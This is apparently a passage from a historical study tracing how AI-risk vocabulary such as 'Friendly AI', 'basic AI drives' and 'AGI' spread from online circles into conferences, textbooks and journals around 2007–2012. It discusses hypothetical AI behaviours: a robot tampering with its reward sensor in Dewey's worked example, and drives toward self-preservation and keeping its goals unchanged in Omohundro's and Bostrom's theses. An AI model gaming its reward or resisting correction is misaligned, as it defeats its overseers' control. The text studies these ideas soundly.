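Goertzel and a few colleagues started the conference that published Omohundro's paper because they thought human-level AI should have its own research conference. On 26 April 2007, Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, invited SL4 subscribers to the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, known as AGI-08. He told them that "non-academics are welcome" and that he hoped to see many of them there. AGI-08 was to be larger and more formal than the small workshop on the subject that he had helped run in Bethesda, Maryland, the year before.

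The AGI conferences mattered for the vocabulary because they were formal. Authors could submit a 12-page paper or a five-page position statement, which anonymous reviewers would assess. The academic publisher IOS Press would print the accepted papers, which would also be free to read online. Someone with no university post could therefore turn an idea from a mailing list into a paper that other scholars could cite without defending a reference to a web page.

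Williams (2007), in *CFP*, sent the same invitation to academics on a mailing list for researchers in knowledge representation, a long-established branch of AI. Klein (2007), in *CFP*, reminded SL4 of the deadline in September. By then, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, was cooperating with the organisers and was listed among the sponsors. Stan Franklin, a professor at the University of Memphis, chaired the conference. The 40 members of the programme committee included Hutter, the designer of AIXI-tl.

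### Memphis, March 2008

The conference ran from 1 to 3 March 2008. Pei Wang of Temple University edited the proceedings with Goertzel and Franklin. The conference website, AGI-08, gives a total of 49 accepted papers but lists 50, because the list includes a talk that was never printed. According to dblp's *AGI 2008*, the printed volume has 32 full-length papers, nine position statements and eight workshop papers.

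Most of the main programme at AGI-08 was ordinary technical research. John Laird presented extensions to Soar, a long-running attempt to model the mind in software, and the philosopher John Pollock described his reasoning system OSCAR. Ronald Arkin spoke about building ethical limits into robots that can kill, so the main sessions already covered AI safety, in the terms of military robotics. The programme also lists Omohundro as chair of a panel on reasoning and as a participant, with Laird and Franklin, in a discussion of the field's future.

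Omohundro presented his paper at a workshop after the conference on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AGI. The workshop's organisers thought futurist meetings often discussed these matters without enough technical knowledge, and wanted a discussion that took account of the research presented in Memphis.

The workshop page on AGI-08 lists ten talks, half of which involved someone from the lists or the organisations behind them. Goertzel gave one on AGI and the singularity, and co-authored two more, with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj on stages of ethical development in AIs and with David Hart on OpenCog, a shared software framework. Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent on SL4, spoke about open source AI. Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, spoke about designing possible futures, and hers is the talk missing from the printed volume. Omohundro's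 talk would be a sixth if his advisory role at the Singularity Institute counts.

The other four came from researchers with less obvious ties. Hugo de Garis of Wuhan University predicted a bitter conflict over whether humanity should build "godlike" machines. J. Storrs Hall, from a nanotechnology institute, gave a more hopeful talk called "Engineering Utopia". Scott Livingston and two colleagues discussed AGI based on reinforcement learning, and Alexei Samsonovich and three colleagues discussed consciousness.

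Of the four expressions, only "basic AI drives" appears in a title at the workshop, while "Friendly AI", "AI box" and "paperclip" are absent. In its first year, then, the series gave a new term a citable source but did little, at least in its titles, to bring the older ones into the academic literature.

### From Arlington to Oxford

The second conference met in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, and its workshop brought in more people from the online circle. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* lists Hanson on the economics of AI, a debate between de Garis and Hall, and a panel on the possibility of a "hard take-off", a rapid rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence. The phrase was already familiar on SL4, where Goertzel (2002) told subscribers in *New Novamente team members sought*, posted that February, that his team was building an AI capable of starting one. But scholars can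 cite little from a panel discussion, and the papers of the next two years did more to get the lists' arguments into print.

*Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010), presented at AGI-10 in Lugano, Switzerland, proposed a hierarchy of motives. At the top is an abstract, unchanging "super-goal" that is supposed to be best for everyone, including the machines. Below it are reflex-like sensations and emotions, which should keep behaviour reasonably correct even if the machine is immature, mistaken, damaged or sabotaged.

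The Institute had also used the word "supergoal" in 2001, but for provisional goals, while Waser's super-goal is permanent. Like the fixed top goal Bostrom recommended in 2003, Waser's is safe only if the builders get it right the first time. The lower layers may catch errors in how the machine pursues the super-goal, but they help little if the super-goal itself is wrong.

Three papers at AGI-11, held in Mountain View, California, in August 2011, took up the Friendly AI problem more directly. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) addressed two common reactions to the problem. Some people immediately suggest a simple design they think is sufficient, and others reply that constraining our creations is unnecessary or wrong. Yudkowsky argued that the problem is solvable but has no simple solution. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a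 starting point for further reflection.

The paper is a much-shortened version of one on the Institute's website. Its short reference list includes Omohundro's AGI-08 paper, Hibbard's 2001 column and, unusually for a Springer volume, a message Hibbard had sent to the SL4 mailing list. The reference dates the message to 2004, which is probably wrong, since the web address it gives is named after the risk chapter the two men argued about in 2006.

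Readers who already followed Yudkowsky learned little from the paper. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, named after the paper's longer version, called it "mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place. Because the paper was a citable summary, an outsider who wanted to dispute the argument could now answer a few pages instead of years of blog posts.

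Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) began with the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 term for runaway self-improvement by machines. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise their expected rewards, which is not what people want from them. He proposed instead a *value learner*, an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function and learns it from experience.

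Suppose an office robot can either tidy up, which gives a reading of 10 on its reward sensor, or tamper with the sensor, which gives 1,000 (all figures here are invented). An agent designed only to maximize reward will tamper. A value learner scores each action under every goal its makers might have intended, and weights each score by the probability of that goal. Say it assigns a 95 per cent probability to its makers wanting a tidy office, in which case tidying is worth 10 and tampering nothing. It assigns the other 5 per cent to their wanting a high reading, in which case tampering is worth 100 and tidying nothing. Tidying then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and tampering has 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the robot tidies.

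If tampering were worth 1,000 by the second goal, its expected value would be 50 and the robot would tamper after all. A value learner's safety therefore depends on the possible goals its builders give it, how they compare the scores, and the rule for what counts as evidence. It still improves on a robot that always tampers. It also closely resembles the Institute's 2001 proposal for an AI that treats its goals as probable interpretations of its makers' intentions, but Dewey expressed the idea in terms that economists and computer scientists already used.

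Criticism of a draft may have influenced Dewey's wording. In April 2011, Tyler (2011) quoted a draft of the paper in an online discussion group, where Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written about reinforcement learning machines without using the term or citing any work in the field. The published abstract uses the term repeatedly. Welch did agree with an appendix arguing that extremely intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly.

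At AGI-11, Waser directly challenged Yudkowsky with "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser than 'Friendly AI'". He set out the kind of reasoning behind it in a LessWrong post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*. He argued that an agent needs others to help it achieve its goals, or at least not to interfere. A sensible community punishes members who behave badly, if only by refusing to cooperate, so a rational agent has a selfish reason to be ethical. He thought evolution and history supported him, because cooperation tends to last and slavery does not.

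This argument is reasonable for agents of similar strength but much weaker for a machine that could achieve its goals without help. As in Yudkowsky's earlier dispute with Goertzel, much depends on whether one AI becomes far more powerful than the others or many keep one another in check. Either way, the paper helped establish Friendly AI as an academic term, since its title makes sense only to readers who know what the term means.

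AGI-12 took place in December 2012 in Oxford, where Bostrom's institute was based. Hibbard presented work there on avoiding unintended AI behaviour and on supporting decisions about safe AI design. By then he was working on the same problem as the people he had argued with on SL4.

### Who came up with "AGI"?

The conferences' name, "artificial general intelligence", has a similar history to the terms they brought into academic literature. Its earliest known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a talk by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which the Foresight Institute put online. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain, can reason with general knowledge and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation.

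Gubrud was warning about arms races. He expected factories that could copy themselves, perhaps every 15 minutes, and thought advanced AI could automate them completely. A country would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage for each generation of copying it missed, so at that speed a one-hour delay would leave it outnumbered by about 16 to one. Rivals would therefore feel great pressure to start building first. The term that later named a research programme began in this paper about the dangers of the technology, but it does not seem to have caught on at first.

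In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he didn't know about Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI in "2002 or so". He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked it better than the alternatives. He rejected "strong AI" because it implied that existing systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves in the right way really has a mind. The phrase "general intelligence" recalled the *g* factor, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

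The mailing lists complicate this account. On 23 December 2001, the entrepreneur Peter Voss invited the Extropians to hear about his new company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)" (*Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, Voss, 2001). Goertzel was still writing "Real AI" on SL4 at the end of February 2002, but he had switched to "AGI" by 20 May, in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*. That August, Voss published a chapter of the book online, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). The book was then titled *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

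Voss's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation website credits him with coining the term in 2001 "with fellow AI luminaries". Goertzel later said in an interview that either Legg or Voss suggested it, during a private email discussion in which Wang preferred "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel's dates are a little unreliable, since he places the second AGI conference in 2010 instead of 2009. Most likely the name came out of emails among these men in late 2001, and "2002 or so" is slightly too late. But if Legg made his suggestion in 2002, Voss already had the term. Establishing which of them thought of it would require the emails.

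"AGI" and "Friendly AI" soon appeared together. In an essay on the morality of AGIs, also from 2002, Goertzel discussed Yudkowsky's theory and asked which value systems would survive as an AI repeatedly made itself more intelligent. The conferences then gave "AGI" an annual event and a series of proceedings with the term in the title, which no mailing list could provide.

### How much was the refereeing worth?

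Reviewers rejected some papers, but not very many at first. *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) reports 67 submissions to AGI-09, substantially more than the year before, so AGI-08 must have had fewer than 67. AGI-08 printed 41 papers in its main sections. The publisher's description of the volume containing Dewey's paper gives 103 submissions for AGI-11.

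| Conference | Submissions | Full papers | Shorter papers | Share accepted in either form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-08 | Fewer than 67 | 32 | 9 | More than 61% |
| AGI-09 | 67 | 33 | 13 | 69% |
| AGI-11 | 103 | 28 | 26 | 52% |

These shares assume that all the printed papers came from the submissions. For full papers alone, the acceptance rate fell from 49 per cent in 2009 to 27 per cent in 2011, close to the rate of about a quarter that was typical of leading AI conferences at the time. But Yudkowsky's and Dewey's papers are six pages long, so they were probably among the 26 short papers, for which the standard was presumably lower. Waser's attack on Friendly AI is ten pages long and was probably a full paper.

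It is less clear what review the most influential paper, Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", went through. Under the AGI-08 call for papers, anonymous reviewers would assess full-length papers and position statements, but the call did not mention workshop papers. Omohundro's paper is ten pages long, which fits neither format, and he posted it six weeks after the main conference's extended deadline. The workshop had its own programme committee, so somebody presumably approved the paper. There is no evidence that it passed the same review as Laird's work on Soar, although a reference to the "Proceedings of the First AGI Conference" gives that impression.

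The people judging the papers also overlapped with the people writing them. Goertzel co-chaired the programme committee of AGI-08, co-edited its proceedings and co-wrote five of the 49 papers. De Garis, Hall and Waser sat on the committee, and De Garis and Hall also spoke at the workshop. Such overlap is common in a new, small field and doesn't mean that the reviewing was dishonest. But acceptance showed approval by people who already took AGI seriously, when many other AI researchers did not.

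The wider field did not shun the series. The AAAI lent its name, and researchers such as Laird and Pollock took part although they could publish elsewhere. But the organisers presented AGI as a break from the "narrow AI" that occupied most of their colleagues. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel as writing that participants at AGI-11, which drew more than 200 people, had noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than before. As an organiser he had every reason to say so, but he was also conceding that the earlier meetings had more of that feel.

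Early citations of the safety papers came largely from the same circle. Yudkowsky cited Omohundro in 2011. In one of his papers for the Oxford meeting, Hibbard cited nine works as examples of the recent interest in ethical AI design. They were by Bostrom, Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Waser, Hibbard himself, and Muehlhauser with Louie Helm. Four of the nine had appeared in AGI proceedings, and almost all the authors had ties to the lists, the Institute or the conferences. Hibbard added that much of this work was closely reasoned but not mathematical, which probably made it less persuasive to computer scientists unfamiliar with SL4.

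## What do the first outside citations show about who carried the terms?

Authors at the AGI conferences were still mostly citing one another when a few established scholars elsewhere began to use the same material. Between 2009 and 2012 it appeared in the leading AI textbook, a philosophy journal and a law review.

### Two citations in a textbook

The textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose third edition came out in 2009. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, 1,200 universities use it. One of its last chapters discusses six risks of AI. Five of them, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might end the human race, gets three and a half pages.

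Russell and Norvig describe three ways this could happen. A system might misread a situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't there and fires back. It might have the wrong utility function, so that an AI built to minimise human suffering eliminates humans. Or it might develop unintended behaviour as it learns, which they consider the most serious danger.

Here they cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on how to design a "Friendly AI", keeping his capital F. They also cite Omohundro's 2008 paper for the idea that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society. Both works had been in print for only about a year.

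They pair the chess program with Minsky's example of a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to solve a mathematical problem. They give the problem as the Riemann hypothesis, whereas Yudkowsky had reported it as Goldbach's conjecture in 2000. They write only that Minsky "once suggested" the example, so it probably spread by word of mouth.

Russell and Norvig's summary of Yudkowsky caused an argument on LessWrong. They write that he thinks designers should build in friendliness from the start, while accepting that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They conclude that the challenge is one of "mechanism design", under "a system of checks and balances". Economists use "mechanism design" to mean writing rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to produce the result the designer wants.

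One reader objected that Yudkowsky did not describe the challenge as one of mechanism design. Another replied that an introductory textbook need not get every term exactly right. The first reader answered that Russell and Norvig had spent five pages explaining mechanism design nine chapters earlier, so they had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. The first reader was right about the mismatch, since Yudkowsky's chapter is mainly about giving one AI goals that will last and has little to do with balancing several AIs against one another.

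In their textbook, Russell and Norvig want an AI's utility function to change with the times. Their example is an AI built in 1800 with the morals of the day, which would now be fighting to restore slavery. Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would protect their utility functions from change also raises a difficulty for this proposal. Russell and Norvig cite him a paragraph later, for the chess program, but do not connect the two points. They had clearly come across both men's work, but the passage is weak evidence that it shaped their thinking.

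Neither author worked for the Singularity Institute. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Singularity Summit, where Omohundro introduced the drives, but one talk is a weak tie. The textbook can therefore count as independent uptake of "Friendly AI". It only partly counts as uptake of "basic AI drives", because the passage uses Omohundro's chess example but not his term.

### Chalmers writes for philosophers

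In his 2010 article on the singularity, Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the subject. He wrote that the discussion had "largely taken place in nonacademic circles", by which he meant internet forums, popular books and the Institute's workshops. He wanted to analyse the main ideas more carefully and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

He started by turning the intelligence explosion into an argument with numbered premises. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

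1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within 30 years.

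Anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to say which premise is false. The AI researcher Drew McDermott tried, arguing that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. If each new machine gains half as much as the last, say 10 points of intelligence, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain never exceeds 20. Chalmers answered that his definitions required every step to be at least a certain size, so McDermott had to explain why steps of that size would stop. Two years after the article, Karnofsky still found this kind of exchange impossible with the Institute's own writing.

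When Chalmers turned to safety, he mostly replaced the Institute's vocabulary with that of philosophy. He divided precautions into "internal constraints" on an AI's values and "external constraints" on its contact with people. He used "Humean", after David Hume, for the view that a highly intelligent mind could have any values at all. On the "Kantian" view, some values are more rational than others, so a more intelligent AI might also be more moral. Chalmers leaned towards the Humean view. Philosophers could join this debate without knowing anything about Friendly AI, because their field had been having it for two centuries.

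Chalmers's bibliography has 50 entries. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have four each, more than anyone except Chalmers, and Hanson and Omohundro have five between them. Together, these four account for 13 entries, more than a quarter. Three of Yudkowsky's four are web pages.

One of the cited works by Hanson is an October 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, in which he argued that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. Within about a year, Chalmers replied in a philosophy journal that an AI much more powerful than people, and with very different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws.

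Chalmers made his strongest reading recommendation on AI values in a note, where he sent readers to the "book-length web document" *Creating Friendly AI*. He said it covered most of the issues in much more depth than he did, and he credited it to the Institute without mentioning Yudkowsky. Because the document is not in his bibliography, a citation count that relies on bibliographies would miss this reference.

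### The reception of Chalmers's article

Some philosophers were scornful. After hearing Chalmers speak in New York, Massimo Pigliucci wrote, in a piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers's problem was that "he reads too much science fiction". But Chalmers was already well known for his work on consciousness, and he could get a hearing where Yudkowsky could not. Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) advertises a talk on the paper in Oxford that May. The Australian National University's research portal now lists 427 citations for Chalmers's article.

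The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed Chalmers's paper with a symposium. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers came up with the idea at a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson. Awret edited the first of two special issues, and the symposium ran to 26 articles. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. He estimated that about four articles fully endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

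Daniel Dennett and McDermott thought subjects such as society's dependence on the internet or the danger of nuclear war deserved the attention more. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

The symposium contributed less to the vocabulary of AI danger than one might expect from its size. Chalmers listed only three articles, by Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy, that focused mainly on how to manage a singularity. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would delay the singularity until people understood it better. Hanson wanted legal contracts to bind AIs, and Yampolskiy wrote about confining AIs.

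Goertzel and Hanson had been active in the online circle for years. Most of the philosophers wrote about topics other than Friendly AI, such as whether a singularity would happen or whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Chalmers had interested them in superintelligence, but there is little sign that he interested them in Friendly AI.

### A law professor finds a web document

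The clearest case of an outsider adopting one of the four terms is *Accelerating AI*, an essay by a Northwestern University law professor, published in April 2010 in the online companion to the university's law review. McGinnis (2010) argued that the United States should fund research into "friendly AI" instead of banning or heavily regulating AI.

McGinnis thought a ban was hopeless because countries would not give up a military advantage, and inspectors could not verify a treaty when AI research "can be done in a garage". He proposed grants instead. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included safeguards, much as the National Institutes of Health chooses medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

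For friendly AI, McGinnis relied on *Creating Friendly AI*, which he cited in seven of his 72 notes, always under the Institute's name. He never mentioned Yudkowsky or Omohundro. By his account, the Institute wanted AI to seek an end to "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He suggested a weaker definition, an AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom. He thought the Institute wanted the government to stay out of the matter, and he disagreed.

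McGinnis used the 2001 document, probably because it was free and easy to find, and so missed the newer argument in the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky wrote to replace it. He wrote that an AI indifferent to human welfare would be much easier to cure than a malevolent one, since programmers could make it weigh human values. The chapter's smiley-face example is about how easily that could go wrong. McGinnis adopted the Institute's term along with a more optimistic view of the problem.

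In his acknowledgements, McGinnis thanked three people for their comments, as well as Michael Abramowicz, with whom he taught a seminar on law and accelerating technology. None of the four has appeared in this account of the lists or the Institute. As far as the record shows, nobody told him about the term in person, and he seems to have found it by reading.

### Who wrote the literature on AI risk?

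In 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute, posted a bibliography of writing on AI risk that begins with Samuel Butler in 1863. Of its 82 entries, 67 appeared in or after 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI*. These 67 can be sorted by their authors' ties to the online circle. A work counts as an insider's if at least one author posted on the lists or LessWrong, had a position at the Institute, or wrote with a member of its staff. A borderline group contains works by authors whose only clear link was through the AGI conferences, and a few by authors whose ties are uncertain.

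| Group | Works | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 47 | 70% | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel, Hibbard, Waser |
| Borderline | 9 | 13% | Hall, de Garis, Kurzweil, Yampolskiy writing alone |
| Outsiders | 11 | 16% | Blake and colleagues, Russell and Norvig, Chalmers, McGinnis |

Insiders wrote at least 70 per cent of the listed works, or 84 per cent if the borderline authors are included. Some of these classifications are debatable. Hibbard and Waser, for example, count as insiders because they argued with Yudkowsky's circle in its own forums, although they rejected many of its beliefs.

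The bigger problem is that Muehlhauser, the head of the Institute, chose the entries, and he naturally knew most about the work of people around him. All ten works listed as forthcoming have an insider among their authors, as one would expect if he heard about drafts from friends. Without those ten, the insiders' share falls to 65 per cent.

His selection rules probably had a larger effect. He generally wanted an extended analysis of AI risk, and he left out most work on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, unless it discussed AI as a threat to human existence. This limit was reasonable, but it excluded a neighbouring field that had developed mostly outside the circle.

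The list does include one book from that field, *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (Oxford University Press, 2009). Chalmers recommended it in the same note as *Creating Friendly AI* and Omohundro's papers. A machine ethicist would presumably have cited many more such books and far fewer reports from the Institute.

The count is therefore better evidence of what the Institute regarded as its own literature than of everyone thinking about dangerous machines. But Muehlhauser had good reason to include any outsider who took the subject seriously, and he found only 11 works by such outsiders in about 11 years.

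### Five bridging figures

Bostrom, Omohundro, Goertzel, Hanson and Shulman wrote or co-wrote 24 of the 67 works, but they helped the terms along in different ways.

Bostrom was the easiest author for scholars to cite. All six of his works on the list had appeared or were forthcoming in journals or edited books. Chalmers named him as one of the few academics who had already discussed the singularity. Bostrom was also an editor of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included the Yudkowsky chapter that Russell and Norvig cited.

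Goertzel mattered more as an organiser than as an author. Of his seven works on the list, four appeared on his own website, one was a blog post, one was an unpublished manuscript, and one was his article for the Chalmers symposium. This is a weaker publication record than Bostrom's, but Goertzel had helped to create the conference that published Omohundro. He also asked SL4 subscribers to forward its call for papers to academic mailing lists, so he was deliberately connecting SL4 with academia. Awret also thanks him "for sound advice" on the symposium.

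Goertzel had once been the Institute's director of research, according to the introduction to a 2020 podcast interview with him, but he did all this without accepting its main conclusion. In October 2010 he published a critique of what he called its "Scary Idea", the argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly and end up with values that left no place for humans. Goertzel wrote that the reasoning made sense "if you accept the premises", which he did not. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) began their public debate on the matter, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, by listing what they agreed on.

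Hanson also spread the Institute's ideas by disputing them. As an economics professor and a research associate at Bostrom's institute, he could publish in places that Yudkowsky could not. The three works that Chalmers cited were a 1994 article in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and the blog post about law. He wrote all three in the ordinary language of economics, so he did more to introduce outsiders to the subject than to spread the four terms.

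Omohundro was an established computer scientist who wrote one very useful paper. He used little special vocabulary in it beyond "drives" and based his argument on utility functions, which any economist or AI researcher would recognise. Russell and Norvig could summarise his chess example in one sentence.

Shulman is the easiest of the five to overlook. Muehlhauser's bibliography lists five of his works, but three are Institute reports and two are conference papers, and Chalmers's bibliography lists none of them. Chalmers and Omohundro both thank him, however. Omohundro said the comments behind his additions came "from some people in here", so Shulman was probably in the room in Memphis. Shulman also let Yudkowsky out of the box in one of the later AI-box games, wrote guest posts for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and wrote an article with Bostrom for the Chalmers symposium.

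Acknowledgements are limited evidence, because authors thank people out of politeness and seldom explain what changed. Chalmers thanked Shulman in a list of six people, along with Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, and McDermott, who later rejected Chalmers's argument. This shows only that Shulman commented on the paper. Omohundro's thanks are much stronger evidence, because he credited Shulman with a particular exception to his own theory.

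Chalmers wrote that an invitation to speak at the Institute's 2009 Summit in New York had "spurred" him to think further about the subject. The Institute therefore helped bring about the article that introduced many philosophers to its ideas, and a citation count would not show this.

### The four terms side by side

The dates found so far make it possible to compare the terms. The first three columns of dates mean "no later than".

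| Term | Coinage | First academic use | First citation | Independent uptake | Years from coinage to uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 2000 | 2003, Bostrom | 2003, Bostrom | 2009, Russell and Norvig | 9 |
| AI box | 2002 | 2003, Bostrom | 2003, Bostrom | 2010, Chalmers (doubtful) | 8 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 2003 | 2003, Bostrom (example only) | None found for the list message | None found by 2012 | – |
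| Basic AI drives | 2007 | 2008, Omohundro | 2009, Russell and Norvig | 2009, Russell and Norvig (argument only) | 2 |

Some of these entries depend on judgement. If describing Yudkowsky's work doesn't count as using his term, the uptake of "Friendly AI" moves to 2010, when McGinnis based a policy on it. Chalmers is a doubtful case for the AI box because he applied the term only to Yudkowsky's games, and he had spoken at the Summit and taken comments from the Institute's staff. Without him, the table would show no independent uptake of the AI box.

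Three of the four first academic uses come from Bostrom's six-page conference paper of 2003. Without it, the earliest known academic appearance of "Friendly AI" would be the critical paper at ETHICOMP in 2008. This is the best evidence in the record that one person could make a difference to these terms. But the 2003 paper did not bring in outsiders by itself, since all the uptake in the table came at least six years later.

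Outsiders took up all three terms within about a year of one another, in 2009 and 2010, though Omohundro's had taken two years and Yudkowsky's eight or nine. The different lags in the last column are therefore weak evidence that printed terms spread faster. "Friendly AI" and the drives even appeared in the same few pages of the same textbook. Print alone would not easily explain why Chalmers and McGinnis cite a web document from 2001. Something else probably made scholars look at the subject around 2009, and they picked up whatever terms were already there.

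### Was it the circle, or something else?

Popular books and journalism may have carried the terms. McGinnis opened with two *New York Times* articles from 2009, one about machines surpassing human intelligence and the other about computer-driven warfare. He cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil in six notes, mostly for the claim that computing power would keep growing, and took the case for alarm from Bill Joy's magazine article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". McGinnis might well have written about dangerous AI even if the Institute had never existed.

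Chalmers had also started thinking about an intelligence explosion long before the Institute invited him, as a graduate student in the early 1990s. It felt like his own idea at the time, but he later thought others had probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The Summit invitation therefore explains the timing of his paper better than it explains his interest in the subject.

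The central idea was already in the academic literature, too. Russell and Norvig, Chalmers, McGinnis and Awret all cite Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion. But according to Chalmers, few people appreciated the article when it appeared, and somebody had to bring it back into circulation. McGinnis's note links to a copy on Accelerating Future, a website that also hosted the transcript of Omohundro's Memphis talk. McGinnis properly credited Good, so readers couldn't tell from the reference alone that he had read the article on a site friendly to the circle.

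This kind of help is hard to measure, and so is uncredited borrowing. Bostrom's paperclip example appears without a source, as does Minsky's mathematical machine in the textbook. Citations are just as likely to overstate influence, because an author may add a reference after finishing the argument, to show that somebody else has written on the subject. Counting citations can therefore make the circle look more or less important than it was.

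Money probably played a part too. Annual conferences depend on donors, and the Summits brought people like Norvig and Chalmers together with the circle. Other small groups may have had equally good ideas but no means of inviting a famous philosopher to hear them. The evidence collected here is too thin to estimate how much money mattered.

A general boom in AI research is a less convincing explanation, because the surge of interest in neural networks began around 2012, after the textbook, Chalmers's article and McGinnis's essay appeared. Growing use of military drones and the press coverage of 2009 fit the dates better, at least for McGinnis.

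These other causes more easily explain why outsiders became interested in the subject than why they used the words they did. McGinnis could learn from Kurzweil and Joy that powerful AI might be coming and might be dangerous. He took his name for the safe kind from the Institute's document, although he may have first heard of it somewhere else. Russell and Norvig likewise discussed Moravec and Kurzweil before turning to Yudkowsky for "Friendly AI". By the time these scholars needed terms, a small group had been coining them for almost a decade and had published enough online and in print for outsiders to find them.

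## Which terms lasted, and which were replaced?

The vocabulary kept changing after outsiders picked up these terms in 2009 and 2010. Within five years, "instrumental convergence" had become an alternative to "basic AI drives", and "AI alignment" was replacing "Friendly AI". The paperclip maximizer kept its name, but scholars came to credit it to Bostrom alone.

### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, named and defined two of the circle's main ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them.

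Bostrom had asserted the first idea in 2003, with his paperclip-making superintelligence, but had hardly argued for it. A philosopher might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and then want it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would answer this objection, but Bostrom did not want to depend on Hume. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He then borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan flawlessly to satisfy it, so he could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

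This definition makes the thesis hard to refute but limits what follows from it. Bostrom noted that he was describing only which combinations are possible, not how easily people could build them. He also claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, would be easier to build than one with human values. That is a separate engineering claim, and he gave no argument for it.

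### From drives to instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence thesis restates Omohundro's argument. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that the underlying idea was the same, and he called Omohundro's two 2008 papers "pioneering". But he objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive.

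In his 2007 talk, Omohundro listed four drives. Bostrom listed five things agents would have reason to seek: self-preservation, keeping their final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He wrote that his treatment also differed in "more substantial ways" but did not say what they were. Comparing the two accounts shows that most of his changes narrowed the claim.

The most important change concerns rationality. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become maximisers of expected utility, because inconsistent agents can be exploited. Bostrom replied that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping a few inconsistent beliefs and may even save effort. He therefore avoided the weakest step in Omohundro's argument two years before Armstrong and colleagues criticised it in print. Bostrom thanks Armstrong,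 among others, so the two may have discussed it.

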